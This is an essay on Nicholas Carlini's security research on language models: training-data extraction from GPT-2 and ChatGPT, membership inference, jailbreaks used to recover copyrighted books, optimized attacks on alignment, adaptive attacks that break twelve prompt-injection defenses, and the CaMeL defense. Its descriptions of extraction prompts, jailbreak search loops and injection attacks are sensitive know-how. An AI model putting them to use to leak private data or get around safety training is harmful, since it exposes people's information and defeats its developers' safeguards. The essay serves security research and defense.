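With differential privacy, estimated exposure fell from 31 to between 1.1 and 3.2. The network's loss on new text rose from 1.17 to 1.69 at the strictest setting and 1.26 at the loosest, and training took 10 to 100 times as long. At the loosest setting ε was a billion, which guarantees nothing, yet exposure was still only 2.8. That is encouraging for anyone who can't use strong noise, but it shows only that one kind of attack failed, whereas at ε = 0.65 there is also a proof that limits what any attack could learn about a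 training example.

### Real text from GPT-2

These were small networks, and most of the secrets were artificial. Many researchers expected large language models to be safer, because they see each document only a few times and hardly overfit. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. The pages were public, which limited the harm, but OpenAI had never released the collection, so the attackers could not use it to design their attack. They proceeded in three steps:

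1. **Generate.** They had GPT-2 write 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). A third started from an empty prompt, a third from an empty prompt with extra randomness in the first few tokens, and a third from short snippets of web text.
2. **Rank.** They looked for samples that GPT-2 found suspiciously easy to predict. Predictability alone is a poor guide, since it also favours text like "I love you" repeated over and over. They therefore compared GPT-2's score with a second measure, such as the score of a smaller model or how far an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the text. A repeated phrase is easy for both. A random identifier that GPT-2 predicts well but the program can't compress has probably come from the training data.
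3. **Check.** With three ways of generating and six ways of ranking, they had 18 combinations, and they took 100 highly ranked samples from each. They searched the web for exact matches, and OpenAI compared the candidates with the training set.

Of the 1,800 candidates, 604 were memorized. The best combination was prompting with web snippets and ranking with the compression program: 67% of the candidates it selected were memorized, compared with 9% when using an empty prompt and ranking by predictability alone.

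Most of the text was fairly dull, including 109 news samples, 79 log files and error reports, and 54 licences and legal notices. But 46 samples named individuals who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private people. The team also found computer code, random identifiers, and text that its publishers had since removed from the web. They extended one code sample into a file of 1,450 lines.

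Some strings came from a single document, but that document often repeated them. In nine such cases, the string occurred between 10 and 311 times. One page contained a long list of web links, each repeated a different number of times, which gave the team a natural experiment on how repetition affects memorization. The full-sized GPT-2 reproduced every link they tested that occurred at least 33 times and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest version reproduced none of the tested links without extra help.

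GPT-2's average loss was only about 10% lower on its training data than on new text, but its loss on a small number of training passages was far lower.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Averages can also mislead in membership inference, which means judging whether a particular example was in a model's training set. The ranking step of the GPT-2 attack is one form of it. Researchers usually reported an attack's accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) criticized this measure with an example. Attack A identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both are 50.05% accurate, but among a million people, A identifies a thousand with certainty and B gives no useful information about anyone.

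A real attack also showed this problem. It classified an image as training data if the model's loss on it was low, and on CIFAR-10 it was right 60% of the time. On the 1% of images with the lowest loss, it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Many images are so easy that any decent model has a low loss on them, whether or not it trained on them.

Carlini and his co-authors therefore recommended reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that an attack identifies) at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or less. The simple loss attack identified no members at all at 0.1%. Their own attack, LiRA (Likelihood Ratio Attack), allows for how difficult each example is. The attacker trains many "shadow" models, some with the example and some without, and fits a bell curve to the losses in each group. The attacker then checks which curve better explains the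 target model's loss:

ratio = p(loss | example was in the training set) / p(loss | example was not)

LiRA found ten times as many training-set members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers still widely regard it as the best membership inference attack at those rates.

Carlini took the same practical approach to two related problems, model stealing and data poisoning. In 2020, Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov showed that an attacker who could query a neural network could copy its parameters almost exactly, layer by layer. Data poisoning involves planting material in a training set. Carlini and colleagues bought expired web domains that popular image datasets still linked to, which gave them control of 0.01% of each dataset.

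### What makes a model memorize more

The GPT-2 attack showed that memorization happens but said little about how much there is. To measure it, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, used models with a public training set. They gave a model the beginning of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. An outside attacker usually can't do this, because it requires the original text. Their main experiments used the GPT-Neo family, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and found three regularities:

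- *Model size.* Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages a model could complete by 19 percentage points.
- *Repetition.* The share also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of times a passage occurred in the training data.
- *Prompt length.* The largest model completed 33% of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450.

To test whether larger models were just better at guessing, the team gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

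These percentages are high because the team oversampled repeated text. From a random sample, they estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of its training set. The patterns were also less consistent in other model families. A 66-billion-parameter OPT model, trained on deduplicated and somewhat different data, reproduced less of the test text than the smallest GPT-Neo model. In another family, removing duplicates cut memorization from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that had occurred fewer than 35 times, but it did not help with passages that had occurred hundreds of times, probably because near-copies remained.

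### ChatGPT

By 2023 most people who used language models used chatbots, which are trained further, in a step called alignment, to act as helpful assistants and refuse some requests. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues first developed a better way to check for memorized text. Earlier attackers had checked their results by hand and had probably missed most of what they extracted. Nasr and colleagues built a searchable index of 9 terabytes of public web text and counted an output as memorized only if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with that text. When they compared newly written news articles with an older dataset, they found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

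ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, seemed to leak almost no training data. Memorized passages made up 0.02% of the tokens it produced, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model that was not a chatbot. Then the team found an unusual kind of prompt that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style, produce text resembling raw web pages, and emit training data about 150 times as often. For $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the 15,000 outputs they examined, 16.9% contained memorized personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

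The most important result came from a follow-up test, in which the team gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and asked it to continue. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while the sibling model completed 75%. ChatGPT had already produced every one of these passages, so the ones it failed to complete were still in the model. Alignment training had hidden the memorized text without removing it, much as obfuscated gradients had hidden adversarial examples. An auditor who used only this standard test would have wrongly judged ChatGPT fairly private.

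The prompt worked on no other production model the team tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing. Fine-tuning can also get around alignment training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes how Javier Rando used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own data. The fine-tuned ChatGPT reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training.

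### Is extraction too rare or too contrived to matter?

One objection to this work is that leaks are rare, and it is partly right. Only about 0.1% of the GPT-2 samples contained confirmed memorized text, though that figure is a minimum because the team checked just 1,800 of 600,000 samples, and even a low rate can expose someone's phone number. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models that anyone can download and found that most models had not memorized most books, in whole or in part. Among the exceptions, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the book's first few words were enough to recover nearly all of it.

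Critics can also point out that attacks mostly recover text repeated in the training data. Carlini's own results support this. Smart Compose showed no sign of having memorized rare canaries, and the 2022 study found that models of that size rarely memorized text that appeared only once in their training data. Removing duplicates therefore helps, but only partly. The evidence for extraction is stronger for famous books, licences and widely copied contact details than for a private message that appears once in a huge dataset.

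A third doubt is whether extraction requires abnormal use. The ChatGPT attack certainly did, but the GPT-2 samples came from ordinary text generation. Memorization can also distort ordinary test results. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI retracted SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, after finding that leading models reproduced its reference solutions almost word for word.

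Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue exactly, and then kept asking for more. Two models complied at once. The other two first needed a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. To avoid counting coincidences, the team counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Their best runs on the first *Harry Potter* book gave these results:

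| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The team used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank them by risk. *Harry Potter* is also an extreme case, and most runs on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. As a control, the team tried a novel that came out after all four models had finished training, and none of them could continue even its opening. All four models are now old, but two of them produced most of a copyrighted book in response to repeated requests, without any trick.

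How easily a model reproduces a work also matters in court. In the two American copyright cases decided by early 2026, judges held that training on books can be fair use and noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial copying in the models' outputs. A German court ruled that both a model's outputs and the text memorized inside it can infringe copyright, a decision then under appeal.

### When a match is evidence of memorization

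As extraction results reached the courts, some researchers began to overstate their findings. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper, a co-author of the ChatGPT study, argued that this measurement was invalid because it counted any match of five or more consecutive words, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed plot summaries, which often included phrases from the book, and the researchers pooled matches from 100 attempts at every excerpt. They removed overlaps of five or more words with the prompt but ran no control for chance matches. Cooper accepted that the longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, were genuine, and thought it plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a great deal of memorized text.

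In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) proposed a general remedy similar to the comparison behind exposure. The tester runs the same extraction procedure on similar text that the model can't have seen, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training. A training passage counts as memorized only if the model assigns it a higher probability than nearly all of these controls. The tester sets the threshold by choosing in advance how many false alarms to accept.

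The length of the passage mattered a great deal. When the target was only 10 tokens long, an open model called OLMo 2 completed 7.5% of the Wikipedia passages from its training data, but also about 1.8% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was good guessing. The test can establish memorization but cannot rule it out, because a different prompt might extract a passage that falls below the threshold.

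For longer passages, the comparison can detect memorization that no user would ever see. With Llama 3.1 70B and one of the books, predictability could not explain a probability above about 10^-27 for a 50-token passage. At that probability, someone would need around 10^27 attempts to obtain the passage once. Cooper and colleagues therefore call text extractable only if it passes the comparison and the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of queries.

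## Attacks on language-model defenses and the move to Anthropic, 2023–2026

Alignment training, which hid ChatGPT's memorized text without removing it, also teaches chatbots to refuse harmful requests. By 2023, users had found many jailbreaks by hand, often by persuading a chatbot to play a role. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether aligned models would withstand inputs an algorithm had optimized to break them.

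### Why failed text attacks proved little

The team tried to make chatbots swear by adding up to 30 tokens to the user's message. An attempt succeeded if the reply contained a chosen toxic word. The attack targeted only the first few tokens of the reply, because a model that starts with harmful text usually continues in the same way.

They tried two existing attack methods, ARCA and GBDA. With the extra tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which has no alignment training, and 61% on LLaMA, a chat model with no explicit alignment. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid toxic text, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA 1%, which made alignment look like a good defense.

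The other possibility was that the attacks were too weak, so Carlini and colleagues tested them on problems known to have solutions. They took snippets of Wikipedia text, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack" it nearly always produces "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack" it is likely to close the bracket. They picked continuations that appeared about once in a million tries and tested whether each attack could find a sequence that produced them. ARCA solved 11% of these problems and GBDA 3%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA solved only 31%. Because the attacks missed most of the solutions known to exist, they can't show that Vicuna has no adversarial prompts.

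Text is hard to attack because it changes a whole token at a time, and gradients poorly predict the effect of such a large change. Pixels can change gradually, so the team turned to open models that accept images as well as text and ran ordinary projected gradient descent on the pixels. The attack succeeded every time on all four versions they tried. Since these models convert images into the same kind of internal numbers as words, the team conjectured that a better search would find harmful text inputs too.

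Later that year Andy Zou and colleagues, including Carlini, published such an attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and keeps the ones that work best. GCG broke undefended models, but it takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimize a 20-token suffix, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

### The complaint about fixed prompts

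By 2025 researchers had proposed many defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material a model reads to make the model act against its user's intent. For example, an assistant summarizing a user's email might open a message that contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger.

Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, objected to how designers were testing these defenses. Many designers reused a fixed list of prompts that had worked on older models. Others ran a generic optimizer such as GCG with little computing power and without adapting it to the defense. The team considered this worse than the testing of image defenses ten years earlier.

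They distinguished three levels of access:

- *White-box:* the attacker has full access to the model.
- *Black-box with logits:* the attacker can only send inputs, but sees the scores behind each output.
- *Black-box, generation only:* the attacker sees nothing except the final output.

An adaptive attack can follow the same loop at every level. The attacker proposes inputs, scores how well they work, selects the most promising, and updates the method of proposing new ones. The team ran this loop in four forms.

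- *Gradient:* they used GCG, on one defense only, because they considered gradient attacks on text still unreliable.
- *Reinforcement learning:* a language model wrote an attack, saw the response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. After 32 such sessions per target, the training procedure adjusted the attacking model's weights to favour what had worked. The attacking model also received the methods section of the paper describing the defense.
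- *Search:* one language model rewrote earlier attacks, while another rated the results from 1 to 10. The program kept a varied pool of the best attempts and stopped after at most 800 queries.
- *Human:* over 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

### Twelve defenses

The team chose twelve defenses of different kinds. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

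| Defense | How it works | Success rate of the strongest automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimization | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known injections | 100% |
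| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | 95% |

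The rows do not rank the defenses, because the team followed each defense's own test procedure where it could, so the tasks and even the definition of success differ. For StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a fixed phrase, while for most of the injection defenses the attacker had to make an assistant misuse its tools in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with email, chat and travel bookings.

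The results also depended on the underlying model. The team reported that AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The 1% came from using Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, on which the attack succeeded only 5% of the time without the defense. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same attack got past Spotlighting 28% of the time. It never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so a perfect score on that model would be no evidence that the defense works.

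GPT-5 Mini also resisted the adaptive search better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time without a defense and 47% with Spotlighting, but at least 99% of the time against Gemini in both cases. Nasr and colleagues wrote that the prompting defenses offered no improvement over an undefended model. That fits the Gemini results, but the drop on GPT-5 Mini is large. They expected a larger search budget to break GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible given how much single runs varied, but they didn't test it.

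Detectors blocked a lot of legitimate work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks without a detector and 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. The team still thought detectors were worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

Automated attacks can also raise their scores without exposing a real weakness. Against StruQ, for example, the attacking model learned to do this by repeating a string many times. The team therefore checked its successful attacks by hand.

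### People against programs

A short program that follows the gradient is better than any person at attacking image classifiers, but in 2025 people were still better than automated search at attacking language models. Contestants beat every challenge in the contest. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search also tried, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

The comparison favors the people because it sets hundreds of contestants against one run of the search. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search outperformed the other two. Most attempts failed. In the published results for GPT-5 Mini, no more than 1.4% of submissions succeeded, with or without a defense. A contest lets people keep trying, but a company could suspend an account after a dozen suspicious messages, so its risk depends partly on how quickly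 it notices them.

### Is unlimited computing power a fair standard?

The team assumed that attackers have a lot of computing power. Defenders can reasonably object that real attackers have limited budgets, and that making attacks more expensive is useful even if a rich attacker could still succeed.

Nasr and colleagues replied that they were asking whether a defense works, not how much effort it takes to break. They accepted that security can depend on how much computation an attack requires, as it does in cryptography, but breaking a cryptographic system requires more computation than current technology can provide. A defense that a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break in 24 hours does not offer that protection.

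Their query counts are a stronger answer to the argument about unlimited computing power. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defense. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Almost anyone can run that many queries, so the argument hardly matters for these defenses. It matters more for GCG and for reinforcement learning, which requires training a model.

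A better objection is that the search against detectors received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a real service can hide. But hiding the design of a defense helped only a little in the one case where the team measured it. Their search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defense and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

### What developers test against

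Developers' testing practices were mixed in 2025. Nasr and colleagues cited documents for Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and xAI's Grok 4 as examples of testing on fixed prompts. They cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix it, as examples of human attacks. They cited a Google paper on defending Gemini against prompt injection as an example of automated search. They urged companies to tell their human testers exactly which defenses a system uses, and academics to attack their own defenses by hand and make them easy for others to try.

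### CaMeL, a defense built around the model

Carlini has also helped design a defense. In March 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti, Carlini and colleagues proposed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which protects AI assistants from prompt injection. It assumes that malicious text may fool the model and limits what the assistant can do as a result, rather than training the model to recognize such text.

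*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but never the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. A "quarantined" model, which cannot use any tools, reads the email and returns an address.
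3. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. The address came from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the user's security policy. If the address is already on a trusted list, the reminder goes out. If not, the assistant asks the user.

Willison had proposed the first two steps in 2023, but on their own they don't stop a malicious email from making the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The last two steps defend against this attack.

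CaMeL guarantees that hidden text can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw the text. It also guarantees that the text can't cause data to be sent anywhere the policy forbids. The text can still mislead the quarantined model about what an email means, but the guarantees hold however cleverly the attacker writes, which is an advantage over a detector. Willison considers a detector that catches 99% of attacks a failure, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

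The guarantee depends on the policies, which somebody has to write and maintain. If the assistant asks for approval too often, users will start to click "yes" without reading. CaMeL's designers acknowledged both problems and wrote that prompt injection was "not fully solved". *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) added that CaMeL writes its programs in a restricted form of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove where information can flow. It proposed a simpler language designed for security.

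CaMeL also makes an assistant less useful. The assistant has to plan before it reads, which suits a request to send Bob a reminder but not a request to do whatever Bob's email asks. Nasr and colleagues wrote that defenses of this type work for a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. They left CaMeL out of their tests because in most of their scenarios the attack was bound to fail against it. They recommended testing such defenses on tasks where the plan depends on what the assistant reads. Their study therefore supports CaMeL's basic design but gives no evidence about the tasks it is most likely to handle poorly.

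### Glaze and the case for publishing attacks

In June 2024, whether to publish attacks at all became a public dispute. Carlini wrote an essay on his motives, *Why I Attack*, that same month. The dispute concerned Glaze, a tool from the University of Chicago that artists had downloaded more than a million times. Anyone can fine-tune an image generator on a few of an artist's pictures and have it imitate the style. Glaze makes small changes to the pictures before the artist posts them, so that the generator learns a different style. These changes are a kind of adversarial example, which the artist uses as a defense and the forger wants to get around.

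Hönig, Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, tested Glaze and two similar tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). Their most effective method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a protected picture, then cleans it up with an ordinary image-enlarging tool. For each of ten artists, they fine-tuned one generator on the cleaned-up pictures and another on unprotected originals, then asked paid online annotators which imitations were better. If the protection had no effect, annotators would prefer each kind of imitation about half the time. For each of the three tools, they preferred the imitations made from protected pictures more than 40% of the time in the median case.

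Glaze worked less well than its designers had reported, even when nobody tried to remove it. The team used a standard fine-tuning script, slightly different from the designers', and annotators preferred 30% of the imitations from protected pictures. The designers' results implied at most 10%. The annotators were not artists, which matters in judging style. Most artists the team approached did not want to take part in a study that would expose the tools' weaknesses.

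The team told the developers of all three tools before publishing. They argued that the tools could leave artists worse off than having no protection, because an artist who trusts Glaze may post work they would otherwise have kept offline. They also thought the problem was permanent, because the artist has to act first and no update can protect a copy that a forger has already downloaded.

In its reply, the Glaze team thanked the researchers for their testing and warning, and released a more resistant version. It argued that noisy upscaling often damages the picture, especially faces and textured or high-contrast work, because it replaces the artist's pixels along with the protection. It later added results from the attackers' code, which produced better images than the team's own version of the attack.

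The main disagreement was about whether imperfect protection is useful. The Glaze team compared its tool to spam filters and antivirus software, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. It argued that artists were being harmed every day, knew the contest was ongoing, and could protect their pictures again after each update. The team has added elsewhere that laws and regulations could take years and arrive too late.

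Both sides have a point, but the comparison with antivirus software is weak in one respect, because an antivirus update protects the computer already in use, while an update to Glaze does nothing for pictures that a forger already has. The update can help with new work, and a tool that stops careless imitators has some value. That value depends on artists knowing how limited the protection is, and an independent attack is one of the few ways they can find out.

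Nasr and colleagues made a similar case for publishing their attacks on language models. They acknowledged that criminals could use the methods, but thought it more dangerous for companies to rely on defenses that only appeared robust. This argument is easier to accept when a developer can fix the problem before publication than when nobody can fix it, as with pictures already online.

### Leaving Google DeepMind

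In March 2025 Carlini announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years to spend at least a year at Anthropic. He said he was leaving because of disagreements over publishing research. He believed that research on security flaws in machine learning should be "open by default", and that scientific papers should state results without promotional spin or legal hedging. He wrote that DeepMind's leadership did not share these beliefs and that getting papers approved had become much harder. He praised his colleagues and immediate managers but kept the details of his complaints private, so outsiders can't check how much DeepMind had restricted publication.

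Carlini had also considered starting a nonprofit or becoming a professor. He chose Anthropic because he wanted to influence the design of leading models before their release, and thought he was better at doing technical work than at advising others. After more than twenty hours of conversations there, he concluded that the company was willing to publish safety findings but kept its methods for training models and building products private. He admitted he had received some special assurances and advised readers never to trust a company completely. The move leaves him working for a company whose products he may need to criticize. He told readers he would reconsider after a year.

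### Automating the attacker

If people are still the best attackers, the supply of skilled people limits how many defenses can be tested. AutoAdvExBench, the benchmark of published image defenses described earlier, measures how far AI agents can replace those people. The agents have to break real defenses, so one that did well would be producing research results. To find the benchmark's 51 defenses, Carlini and colleagues started with over 600,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 suitable ones with public code. After several hours of work on each, they got the code for only 46 papers to run.

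The first version of the study, in March 2025, shows where agents got stuck. The team divided an attack into four steps, and the best agent on real defenses, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far:

| Step | Defenses completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier on an image | 31 |
| Make the whole defense differentiable, so that it has a gradient | 22 |
| Attack with a single step along the gradient | 13 |
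| Attack with many steps | 11 |

An attack counted as successful if it reduced the classifier's accuracy to less than half. Many failures were unrelated to security. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. But the models also failed against obfuscated gradients. When a gradient pointed the wrong way, they never found a fix, though researchers had published several. Giving the models a paper that explained how to break the defense did not help much.

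These attacks cost less than $4 per defense, so even a modest success rate could save a researcher a lot of time. The increase to 37% in the later conference version suggests that much of the difficulty came from the limits of early 2025 models rather than from the task.

At Anthropic, Carlini has also studied what AI agents can do with ordinary software. In February 2026 he described how a team of Claude agents working in parallel had built a C compiler, which Willison called the most convincing story so far about the abilities of the new Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini has also worked on using models to find security flaws. In April, according to Willison (2026), Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release and offered it only to security researchers through Project Glasswing. Later that year, during a dispute over US export controls on Anthropic's models, Willison noted reports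 that Carlini and two colleagues were meeting Commerce Department officials.
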